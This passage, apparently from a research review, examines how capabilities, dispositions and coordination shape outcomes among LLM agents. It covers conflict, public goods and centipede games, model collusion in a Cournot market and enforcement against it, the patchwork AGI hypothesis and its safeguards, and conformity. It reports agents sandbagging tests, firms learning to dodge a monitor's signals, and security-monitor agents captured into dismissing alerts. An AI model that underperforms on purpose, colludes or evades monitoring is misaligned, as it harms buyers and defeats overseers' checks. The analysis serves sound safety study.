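But the number of units alone did not explain the results when the researchers held it fixed and changed the mixture of attitudes. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's Selfish strategies still did well, largely because those strategies cooperated more readily. Groups made up entirely of GPT's Selfish strategies earned almost the lowest possible total, even though the agents had the same powers and the same kind of instruction in both cases.

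Selection also did not produce one kind of agent for every situation. The winning model changed from game to game, and in small groups several combinations survived together. Increasing users' exposure to each other from 4 games per generation to 16 changed little. Making users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings cut the Collective share in the small common resource groups from 56 to 12 per cent. Welfare nevertheless rose slightly, from 91 to 94 per cent, because most users switched to Gemini's Selfish strategies, which seldom exhausted the resource in groups of four. Even an assessor who knew that selection would favour "Selfish" agents could have wrongly predicted a fall in welfare.

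### What selection leaves to describe

Selection explains how a distribution of goals and dispositions changes, but the distribution still matters. Peppered moths became mostly dark in soot-blackened woods because birds found the pale ones more easily. A biologist who knows this still has to describe the moths by colour.

The direction of selection also depends on who gains from an agent's actions. In the hostile market, users might copy an agent that ruined A, because its owner would win some of A's customers. In the compatible market, the same attack would earn the owner nothing, so nobody would have a reason to copy the agent. Competition would therefore push the agents in different directions, even though the shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 in both markets.

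The speed of imitation also matters, because the population may never settle if developers release new models or change their instructions before imitation has had time to work. Willis and colleagues make no claim about how quickly real users would reach the mixtures in their simulation. They also leave out brand loyalty and switching costs, and present their results as a warning about risks, not a forecast. People can also change the rewards. A marketplace that tracked reputations or limited what each agent could take might make cooperative agents more profitable, and selection would then favour them.

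### When capabilities are enough

A capabilities-only description is a fair approximation when realistic differences in goals would not change the prediction. Uncertainty makes these differences irrelevant if misplaced trust would do far more harm than peace would do good, no defence takes fewer resources than attack, nobody can reverse the damage, and the agents actually plan for the worst. Instrumental convergence does so if the agents all need large amounts of the same scarce thing and at least one has a real chance of getting nearly all of it. Selection does so if competition has already removed most differences in goals and the rewards stay the same over the period being predicted.

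Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of competing AGIs comes close to meeting the first two sets of conditions, because a successful attack is final and the winner may control everything. If real systems were like that, an assessor who knew only how quickly each side could attack and defend would know most of what mattered. In the four-agent market, by contrast, the platform can refund payments and close accounts, no agent can take over the world, and any operator might install a new model next week.

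The open web falls between the two, since help may arrive too late but most attacks do limited damage. An assessor there could make the prediction twice, once assuming the agents' goals are compatible and once assuming they conflict. If the two predictions match, the assessor can safely leave the goals out.

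## What dispositions AI agents have, and whether they change outcomes

When the two predictions differ, an assessor has to find out how the agents tend to behave. An agent's actions depend on both its abilities and its tendencies, so the assessor needs a way to tell the two apart.

### Where capability ends

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. This distinction is harder to apply when an agent fails to do something, because the agent may have been unable to do it or not inclined to.

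Suppose agents B and C would both save money by sharing a delivery service, but B never agrees to it. B may lack the ability to negotiate such a deal, or it may have the ability and not use it. An assessor can test this by changing B's instructions while keeping its model, tools and budget the same. If B then makes the deal, it already had the capability. If it still doesn't, the assessor has learned little, because a different instruction might have worked.

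*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). The difference matters most when an agent underperforms on purpose. Suppose D does just well enough in tests to earn its 10 per cent share of the four-agent market, but could do three times as much. D's true share is then 25 per cent, A's falls from 40 to 33 per cent, and the effective number of units rises from 3.3 to 3.8. Even a description that records only capabilities therefore assumes that agents are disposed to do their best when tested.

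The same model can also behave differently under different instructions, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with its collective and selfish prompts in the imitation experiment. The model's skills were the same under both prompts, so the disposition belongs to the agent as configured, including its instructions. An assessor could usefully record how a model behaves now and how much instructions can change that behavior.

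Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include a scale of goal complexity in capability, which makes the boundary between capability and disposition less clear. They count a goal as more complex if it comes with constraints, such as achieving one thing without letting another happen, so restraint can take skill. B's client might tell it to win customers without sending A fake orders, and B might send them anyway because it lost track of the ban during a long plan. The assessor could check by giving B a short task with the same ban. If B obeys it, lack of skill becomes a more likely explanation for the earlier failure.

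Their highest grade causes a different difficulty, because at that level more capability can change which goals an agent has. Such an agent can generate its own goals and interpret vague instructions, so the less a client specifies, the more the agent has to fill in.

### Too little and too much

More of a capability should never make an agent worse at a task, but a disposition can be too strong as well as too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurement method on this difference. In one of its examples, an agent chooses between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1 per cent chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). An agent that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500.

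They place risk aversion on a scale from about −3 to +3, where higher means more cautious. For this question, the suitable range runs from −3 to 1. The chance that an agent chooses well is

A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the agent's risk aversion, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and a controls how sharply success falls near each end. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and A is a constant that makes the highest chance equal 1. For a range of this width, the method adjusts a basic slope of 1 to about 1.65. The chance of choosing well is then 100 per cent when θ is −1, 90 per cent at 0, 54 per cent at 1 and 17 per cent at 2. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes a standard one for capability, where more is always better.

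Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. They then prompted six families of models towards one extreme or the other of a tendency. Tendencies estimated from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and disposition together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence that capability scores leave out information useful for predicting behaviour, but weaker evidence about how models behave without such prompts.

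### Measuring concern for others

Social value orientation is the weight that someone gives to another's payoff compared with their own. The psychologists Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf published a test for it in 2011, called the slider measure. It has six questions, each offering nine ways to divide money between oneself and another person. The tester averages the amounts and calculates an angle:

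angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)).

Someone who keeps an average of 85 and gives the other person an average of 85 scores 45°. Keeping 100 and giving 50 scores 0°, and keeping 85 and giving 15 scores −45°. Under the usual cut-offs, people above about 57° are classed as altruistic, those from 22° to 57° as prosocial, those from −12° to 22° as individualistic, and those below −12° as competitive.

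The tangent of the angle is the weight an agent gives to the other person's money. At 45° a dollar for the other person counts as much as a dollar for oneself, and at 0° it counts for nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on goals, with the ranks again treated as profits, an agent with weight *w* prefers restraint to attack if 3 + 3*w* > 4 + *w* when the other agent shows restraint, and if 1 + 4*w* > 2 + 2*w* when the other agent attacks. Both conditions hold only if *w* is above 0.5, which corresponds to an angle above about 27°. An agent at 25° would be classed as prosocial but would still attack, so an assessor should record the angle as well as the label.

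*Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to give language models this test. A later review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports that most models score as prosocial, but it also finds evidence that their values vary across situations.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses the Centipede Game to test whether the angle is connected to behaviour. Two players alternate, each choosing to take or pass. The shared sum starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn for six turns. Whoever takes gets 75 per cent of the sum and ends the game, so taking on the first turn earns 30 and taking on the sixth earns 180. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version and split the money equally in the other. The paper compares results from eight models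 with those from 326 people.

The models took the money less often when told to act like people with higher angles, except at the last turn of the version where passing left both players with nothing. The instructions also reduced the models' average error relative to the human results, by 25 per cent in that version and 36 per cent in the other.

These gains started from a low base. In the version that could end with nothing, random choices still matched people better than all but two of the models did. In the version with an equal split, GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely, but it usually failed a test of whether it understood the rules. When Saponara and colleagues gave models the slider questions without assigning an angle, the scores depended on the type of prompt and the order of the questions. The questions therefore don't reliably measure a model's angle, though assigning an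 angle is a useful way to instruct a model.

### Four models and one conflict

A game in which agents choose between attack and restraint allows a more direct comparison of the agents' dispositions and their situation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, the Oxford researcher Maxim Chupilkin ran 320 games with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini and Claude Sonnet. The payoffs had the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A game ended after the first attack, which counted as a war, or after ten peaceful periods. All the games were self-play, with copies of one model in every position.

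In the baseline, two agents played without knowing how long the game would last. The other versions each changed one thing, either adding a third agent, letting the agents post public messages, or telling them that there would be exactly ten periods. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each model in each version. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war for each combination, derived from the averages Chupilkin reports.

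| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Messages | Known end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 96.3 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 30 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Average | 65.0 | 81.3 | 42.5 | 100 | |

The averages for the four versions range from 42.5 to 100 per cent, a spread of 57.5 percentage points, and those for the four models range from 32.5 to 96.3 per cent, a spread of 63.8. By this comparison, the choice of model mattered about as much as the rules did. A fuller calculation gives a similar answer, with the model accounting for about 45 per cent of the variation among the 16 results and the version for 34 per cent. The remaining 21 per cent comes from models reacting differently to the same change.

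Much of the difference between models comes from Claude Sonnet. Without it, the models' averages span only 21 points, while the averages for the versions of the game span 43. Four models are too few to show how widely dispositions vary, and Chupilkin could have made the effect of the rules larger or smaller by choosing different rule changes. The more dependable result is in the baseline column, where agents with identical options and payoffs fought in none of the games or in nearly all of them, depending on the model.

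The models did not differ once they knew when the game would end. Attacking is the better choice in the last period because there is no future cooperation to lose. Both agents can work this out, so they have no reason to hold back in the period before either, and the same reasoning continues back to the first. Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline, ended all 20 of these games in war. An assessor who knew that the agents had been told when the game would end could have ignored their dispositions.

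Adding a third agent raised the average war rate by 16.3 points, from 65 to 81.3 per cent, which fits the realist claim that several powers are more dangerous than two. But part of the rise would be expected even if the agents behaved the same, because with more agents there are more chances for one to attack. Suppose each copy of GPT-5 Mini independently had a 50 per cent chance of attacking. At least one of two copies would then attack in 75 per cent of games, which matches the observed war rate, and at least one of three would attack in 87.5 per cent. The same calculation for all four models predicts an average war rate of about 71 per cent with three agents, which accounts for roughly a third of the rise. The rest suggests that the agents also behaved differently when there were three of them, as Claude Sonnet clearly did.

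Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period, which suggests that most of them came from how the agents opened the game. When agents could send messages, the number of first-period wars fell to 33. Reassuring messages can't explain that drop, because agents saw each other's messages only in later periods. Knowing that they could communicate may have been enough, or the models may have responded to the changed prompt.

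Chupilkin varied the number of agents but not their relative power. Every agent had the same choices and could do the same damage, so the experiment doesn't test a market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The experiment shows that disposition can matter a great deal when capability is equal. It is still unknown whether disposition would matter as much as a large difference in capability.

### Agents that ignore the stakes

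An agent that cooperates with copies of itself might be responding sensibly to its situation, or it might cooperate whatever the situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using 3,950 games and five models. In each game, six players started with 40 units apiece and had ten rounds to put 120 units into a shared pool. A player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round. If the pool fell short, a catastrophe might wipe out everything the players had kept. The researchers varied the probability of the catastrophe from 0 to 100 per cent.

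If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes and the risk is *p*, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent, and by meeting the target exactly when it is above. At zero risk, a contribution costs the player money and helps nobody.

In self-play, four of the five models contributed close to 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk. Human groups under the same rules reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

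Huynh and colleagues then replaced loaded phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones, but players still contributed when the risk was zero. Adding the statement that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" had a larger effect. The table gives the average number of units each player contributed.

| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Original prompt, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
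|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With that sentence, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from contributing little at low risk to contributing its full share at high risk. Claude Haiku and Gemini stopped contributing when there was no risk, but still gave a full share at 10 per cent. Extreme caution could explain the full share at 10 per cent, since a player who dreads losing everything may prefer a certain 20 units to an average of 36, but it can't explain the contributions at zero risk under the original prompt.

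Lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain every model's behavior. When asked separately, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they still contributed nearly the same amounts. Huynh and colleagues treat this as a gap between answers and play, and don't claim to know what the models compute. For an assessor, an agent's correct answer about a situation is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in that situation.

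The models responded to how other players behaved. In 1,000 further games, the researchers gave one model five partners that followed fixed rules, such as always contributing 0 or always contributing 4. The group could never reach 120 if the partners always gave 0, and would reach it without the model if they always gave 4. Contributing nothing was best in both cases, but no model did so consistently. In games with partners that gave fixed amounts, the kind of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for four of the models. Risk, including its interaction with the kind of partner, explained at most 5 per cent.

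Some of this waste may come from limited ability. Grok contributed an average of 16 more units per game after partners who always gave 4 had already filled the pool. The prompt didn't show the running total, so the model may have added it up wrongly. Showing the total would be an easy way to test whether Grok tends to give too much or is making an arithmetic mistake.

### One different member

Small differences in disposition had large effects when Huynh and colleagues put two models in the same group. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game, but five copies of Gemini and one of Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. With full shares of 20 from each copy of Gemini, the pool came to 118, 2 units short of the target of 120.

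Every player in these groups had the same money and the same moves, so a record of their capabilities would not have distinguished the groups that succeeded from those that failed. Testing Gemini alone would not have revealed the problem either. The effect of adding Qwen depended on which other models were in the group. Groups of Claude Haiku or Grok could cover its missing contribution because they gave more than necessary.

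The researchers also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen. Everyone in a group faces the same catastrophe, so a player who contributes 2 units less keeps 2 more if the money survives. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, the groups that imitation produced reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent if the model had been picked at random.

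In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A player's earnings now depended on many different groups, so doing slightly better than the five other players in a failing group mattered less. This is consistent with the imitation experiment with hundreds of users, where selfish strategies spread in large groups. That study increased the number of players in each game, while this one kept six players per game and increased only the population. The winner could change if imitation was weak or one of the models was removed.

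### Altruistic and selfish populations

Dispositions can also change what happens to a shared resource. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated people fishing in a common lake. The agents chose how hard to fish, could punish others at some loss to themselves, and voted on a rule for the group. They needed a steady supply of fish to survive, but nobody told them how their actions affected later results. The lake recovered slowly in a harsh environment and quickly in a rich one.

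The researchers first used simple programmed agents. In the harsh environment, altruistic populations, which limited their catch, lasted longest. In the rich environment, mixed populations did best, followed by selfish ones. Altruistic populations did worst there because some of their members caught too little and starved. A disposition that helps in one environment can therefore do harm in another, even if the agents' abilities are the same.

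Gupta and colleagues gave each language-model agent a starting belief, such as that it should preserve the lake for future generations or catch as many fish as possible. They used seven models and ran each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds. They then estimated how much of the variation in survival time each possible cause explained.

| Source of variation | Harsh environment | Rich environment |
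|---|---|---|
| Model | 6% | 28% |
| Proportion of altruists | 2% | 2% |
| Combination of the two | 11% | 4% |

In both environments, the choice of model mattered more than the proportion of altruists, though most of the variation came from other sources. In the harsh environment, starting with altruists helped the larger models, but the smaller ones collapsed early regardless of the starting mix.

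The apparent effect of underlying dispositions may partly reflect capability, which also differs between models. Smaller models may have emptied the lake because they couldn't work out how fast it was recovering, in which case some of the 28 per cent reflects skill. The experiment also limited the influence of assigned attitudes by letting agents revise their beliefs every round, which may be why those attitudes appeared not to matter. Still, the experiment shows that an assessor would learn little from the words "altruistic" or "selfish" in an agent's instructions without knowing which model receives them.

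### When individual detail can be left out

An assessor may not need to record every difference between agents, because agents that differ individually can produce similar results as a group. In Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues' *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), hundreds of LLM agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma that people had played earlier on the same networks. Each agent played with its immediate neighbours. With Meta's Llama 4, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

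Individual agents behaved differently from individual people, however. On the regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7 points. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, but agents on the regular network that had just defected were less likely to cooperate in that situation.

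This suggests that an assessor who wants to predict only the general level of cooperation could leave out many details about each agent. But the choice of model could not be left out, because the nine models that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared on the regular network produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers chose Llama 4 because it came closest to the human results. They think group-level agreement with human results can inform forecasts under conditions close to the original experiment, but not predictions of how agents would respond to new incentives or a new policy.

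How an assessor should describe dispositions also depends on the kind of outcome. The level of cooperation in a network of 625 agents is an average, so one unusual agent barely changes it, and opposite differences can cancel out. The shared pool had a threshold, with 118 units counting as failure and 120 as success, so one agent's last move could decide the result. An assessor might therefore describe the agents in an ordinary market by their average disposition, but would need to know about the most aggressive agent if one attack could bring down a payment system.

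### How stable the dispositions are

A measured disposition is useful only if it lasts until the agent's next decision. When Huynh and colleagues reworded their instructions in two ways without changing the rules, four of the five models contributed almost the same amounts as before. The exception was Grok, whose average contribution fell from 35 units to 21 under one of the new wordings. Deleting two hints about an equal split raised Qwen's average from 18 to 35, so a model that seems steady under one change may shift under another.

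A disposition is less likely to carry over from one situation to another. Claude Haiku's selfish strategies rarely contributed to the common fund in the imitation experiment, but the same model gave a full share to the shared pool when told to care only about its own payoff, even at a risk of 10 per cent. Claude Sonnet went from no wars to only wars when it knew how long the game would last. The label "cooperative" would therefore fit each model in only some of these situations.

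Other agents can also change a model's behaviour, though some models are easier to influence than others. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) placed 225 agents in a city of nine districts, where residents were most satisfied when their district was half full. An agent could often raise its own satisfaction by leaving a quiet district for a crowded one, but only at others' expense. For example, moving from a district with 20 residents to one with 30 raises the mover's satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.88 but lowers the two districts' total from 43.0 to 41.7.

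OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly made such moves, but became more willing to sacrifice their own satisfaction when the agents shared a message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models favoured the common good throughout. Li and colleagues call this altruism inherent, which seems too strong because they had told every agent to consider the city's total satisfaction as well as its own. But their results show that models can respond differently to the same instruction and the same social pressure.

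New model versions are perhaps the most serious problem for an assessor. In Saponara and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 always passed in the version of the Centipede Game that could end in an equal split. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the money from the third turn onwards. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model to be less eager to please, though they did not test this. If B's operator had made that upgrade, B would have become less cooperative, though most people would have expected it only to become more capable. A record of B's disposition should therefore include the model version, the instructions and the test situation, and the assessor should repeat the test when any of them changes.

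## Patterns of interaction and what counts as one unit

An assessor who had measured the capabilities, goals and dispositions of A, B, C and D would still have to decide how many units to count. Counted separately, the four agents in the market have an effective number of 3.33. If B, C and D act together, their shares of 30, 20 and 10 per cent become a single share of 60, which is larger than A's 40. The squared shares are then 0.36 and 0.16, and the effective number falls to 1 / 0.52, or 1.92.

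The agents' capabilities stayed the same in this example, and their goals could have too. In the hostile market, B, C and D already wanted A's customers, and the only difference is that they now coordinate.

### Deciding who counts together

Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, defines an agent as an individual or a collection of individuals "presumed to be acting in concert". Counting agents under this definition requires first judging who coordinates with whom. Poulshock is a realist, but he treats relationships as part of structure, whereas Waltz excluded alliances from it. He assumes that an agent would rather face five rivals with one unit of power each than one rival with five units.

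In his model, an agent's utility is its own power raised to a fixed exponent, divided by the sum of every agent's squared power. When A's rivals combine, A's power stays at 40, but the divisor rises from 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000 to 40² + 60² = 5,200, so A's utility falls by 42 per cent. The effective number falls by the same proportion because it has the same sum in its denominator.

Relationships also affect how much total power there is later. With the values Poulshock uses, a unit of power spent on helping another agent adds two units to that agent's power, and a unit spent on attack removes three. Suppose two equally powerful agents each spend a tenth of their power on the other in every period. If they help each other, both grow by 10 per cent per period (0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1). If they fight, both shrink by 40 per cent (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6). A list of each agent's current share of power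 would be the same in both cases. Poulshock chose these values because they produced the behaviour he wanted, so the exact rates mean little.

There are several plausible ways to count AI agents. Suppose A and D run on the same model, and B and C have the same owner.

| What counts as one unit | Shares (per cent) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3.33 |
| All agents on one model (A with D) | 50, 30, 20 | 2.63 |
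| All agents with one owner (B with C) | 50, 40, 10 | 2.38 |
| All agents in one coalition (B with C and D) | 60, 40 | 1.92 |

What counts as one unit depends on the question. A and D share a model, and a flaw in it could disable both on the same day, so someone studying breakdowns would count them as one unit. Someone studying competition might count them separately, since they may still compete fiercely for customers.

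### Copies, owners and cheap coordination

AI agents will probably coordinate more easily than people do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims. One agent can also deal directly with every member of a large group, where a human organisation would need layers of managers. Copies may be able to coordinate without messages, since each can guess what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place.

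Rivalry doesn't rule out coordination either. In the 1880s the European powers competed for colonies, but they still agreed on rules for dividing Africa, and their rivalry gave Africans little protection. People who rely on competing AIs to restrain each other could also find that the rivalry gives them little protection. The analogy shows only that this is possible, because those governments already had diplomats, treaties and long experience of bargaining, while two shopping agents that have just met may have none of these.

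Copies of a model have the same weights but may serve different clients. If two rival shops each use a copy of A's model and instruct it to "sell as many of your client's printers as you can", the identical instructions put the copies in conflict. In Chupilkin's baseline games, copies of GPT-5 nearly always fought each other, while copies of Claude Sonnet never did. Knowing that two agents are copies is therefore not enough to predict whether they will cooperate.

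Common ownership is a better reason for counting agents as one unit, because an owner can pool their profits or order them to cooperate. But many companies run agents for customers who compete with one another, and an owner may not know what its agents are doing.

An assessor could instead look for agents that make sacrifices for each other. If B gives up a sale it could have won so that C can have it, and C later does the same for B, they are behaving as one unit regardless of their models or owners. This test needs records of how the agents treat each other, which a list of capabilities and goals doesn't include.

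### Acting together under different rules

Agents may coordinate without exchanging messages. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that firms run by language models divided such a market between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of stopping this.

Lin and colleagues' market had two firms and two products. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total output. In the relevant case, one firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

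- If each firm chooses its best response to the other, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price of both products is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round.
- If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units and sells them at 70. Each firm then earns 1,800.

When each firm leaves one product to the other, each product has only one seller, although there are still two firms. Each firm gains about 356 per round, while buyers get fewer units at a higher price.

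Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 games under each of three conditions. In the first, firms had no special rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and could issue warnings, fines and temporary suspensions, as well as credits for returning to competition. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive result.

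| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The models and their instructions to make a profit were the same under all three regimes, so capabilities and assigned goals cannot explain the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain it with a condition for deterrence. A firm that cares only about profit will stop colluding if

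probability of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ gain from collusion.

A penalty with a 50 per cent chance of being imposed would have to be at least about 711 to outweigh a gain of 356. A written ban with no penalty gives a firm that weighs only gains and penalties no reason to stop. An agent strongly disposed to obey written rules would have stopped anyway, so the ban's weak effect is also evidence about the models' dispositions. With GPT-5 Mini in both firms, the average score rose under the ban, from 2.93 to 3.60.

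The enforcement program looked for specialisation and concentration, the same signs the researchers used to score collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing fully. Fines were also common, with 427 over the 90 games.

In the same experiment, using copies of one model did not make two firms more likely to collude. Without rules, pairs of firms on the same model had an average score of 2.98, compared with 3.22 for pairs on different models.

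### Abilities that no member has

The four-agent market example relies on the assumption that capabilities add up when agents pool them. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes groups for which that assumption is wrong. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that artificial general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

The paper's example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent manages the job and assigns parts of it to the others. Another searches for company filings and market news, a third extracts figures from the documents, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The manager then writes the summary. No single agent has all the skills and tools the report requires, but the group does.

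Suppose a task has three steps, and each of three agents can do a different step 90 per cent of the time and the other two steps never. Tested alone on the whole task, every agent scores zero, so adding up their scores would predict zero for the group. Together they succeed 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of the time. Such a patchwork would fail more often on longer tasks, since a chain of ten such steps would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time unless the agents caught each other's mistakes.

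Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to grow mainly because specialists are cheaper. A company has little reason to pay for the most capable model when a cheaper one can do the job. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general abilities will emerge later, if at all. Common communication standards could quickly remove that obstacle. A more capable managing agent could also produce a sudden jump in the network's abilities by making better use of existing agents. People might fill the remaining gaps, for instance by doing physical tasks.

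No single test would show that a patchwork AGI had arrived, so the paper proposes several signs to watch for:

- Groups regularly solve tasks that none of their members can, across a wide range of subjects.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete become harder.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability more often.
- Some agents form stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which the paper calls "intelligence cores".

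The hypothesis is plausible but untested. Its premise that no single model is general enough is based partly on models failing at software tasks that take people more than about three hours, and newer models have passed that limit. If one model can fill every role in the financial report, a group of its copies adds speed more than new abilities. But the copies could still differ in access. An agent with a company's bank password and an agent that can run code could do something together that neither could do alone.

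The paper proposes four layers of safeguards. Market design covers the rules of the environment, such as verified identities, limits on contact with the outside world and automatic halts when activity spikes. Baseline agent safety covers the standards each agent must meet before it joins, such as being reliably interruptible by people. Monitoring and oversight involves looking for risks in the network as a whole, and regulatory mechanisms cover legal liability, insurance and limits on concentrated power.

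Tomašev and colleagues see difficulties with several of these measures. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless buyers will pay more for certified agents. Agents may learn to stay just below any known threshold, so the paper suggests keeping some thresholds secret. A market cut off from the outside world would be safer but much less useful. Most of the market rules also need someone to run the market, and the open web has no such operator.

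### Groups that stick to the opposite view

A group can also reach a position that most of its members would not have chosen. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opposed opinions. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' current opinions and asked which of the two opinions it supported. The agents gave no reasons and remembered nothing. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from support for renewable energy or fossil fuels to a preference for cats or dogs.

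Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so *m* runs from −1 to 1. Nearly all the results fitted one formula for the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + h))].

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning.

For example, when β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 60 per cent of the time. The group settles where *m* = tanh(β(*m* + h)), which for these values has three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one is a tipping point. If fewer than about 60 per cent of the agents start with the second opinion, the group will probably move to near-unanimity for the first. If more than that do, about 97 per cent will probably end up holding the second, even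 though every member leans towards the first.

This can happen only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weaker than

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27.

More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met these conditions with Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 30 per cent with GPT-5 Mini. Gemma groups that began evenly divided came to favour classifying people by gender identity rather than biological sex. Groups in which 90 per cent of the agents began with the opposite view almost always kept it. On energy, groups of the same model came to favour renewables from every starting point.

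De Marzo and colleagues call the unexpected outcomes "misaligned" because a group has gone against its own usual tendency, not against human values. The agents had only the opinions of others to go on, so they may have conformed more than agents with evidence or a task would.

Even so, capabilities and dispositions are not enough to predict a group's opinions. Two groups with the same model, size and connections can hold opposite opinions because they started with different ones. An assessor could measure β and h by testing one agent at a time, but would also need to know the group's current opinions and which agents can see them.

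### Forecasting capture

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested whether a group's normal behaviour could predict how it would respond to hostile members. Twelve agents, all running on Llama 3.1 8B, acted as security monitors and chose whether to pass an alert to a human or dismiss it. They met in random pairs and remembered their last five meetings. Their instructions said they would earn 100 points for matching a partner's choice and lose 50 for differing, so the experiment built in some pressure to conform.

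Two of the alerts differed by a single minor record. Agents working alone dismissed one 39 per cent of the time and the other 34 per cent, and this small gap depended on the order of the options. In groups whose members could not see each other's reasons, the gap reversed and grew to 28 percentage points, which testing agents alone would not have revealed.

After 15 normal rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert. To forecast the effect, they used only records from the normal rounds, which showed how often agents dismissed the alert after seeing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals in their last five meetings. If the ordinary agents dismiss at rate *m* and *k* of the 12 agents are committed, the chance that a partner dismisses is roughly

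((12 − *k*)*m* + *k*) / 12.

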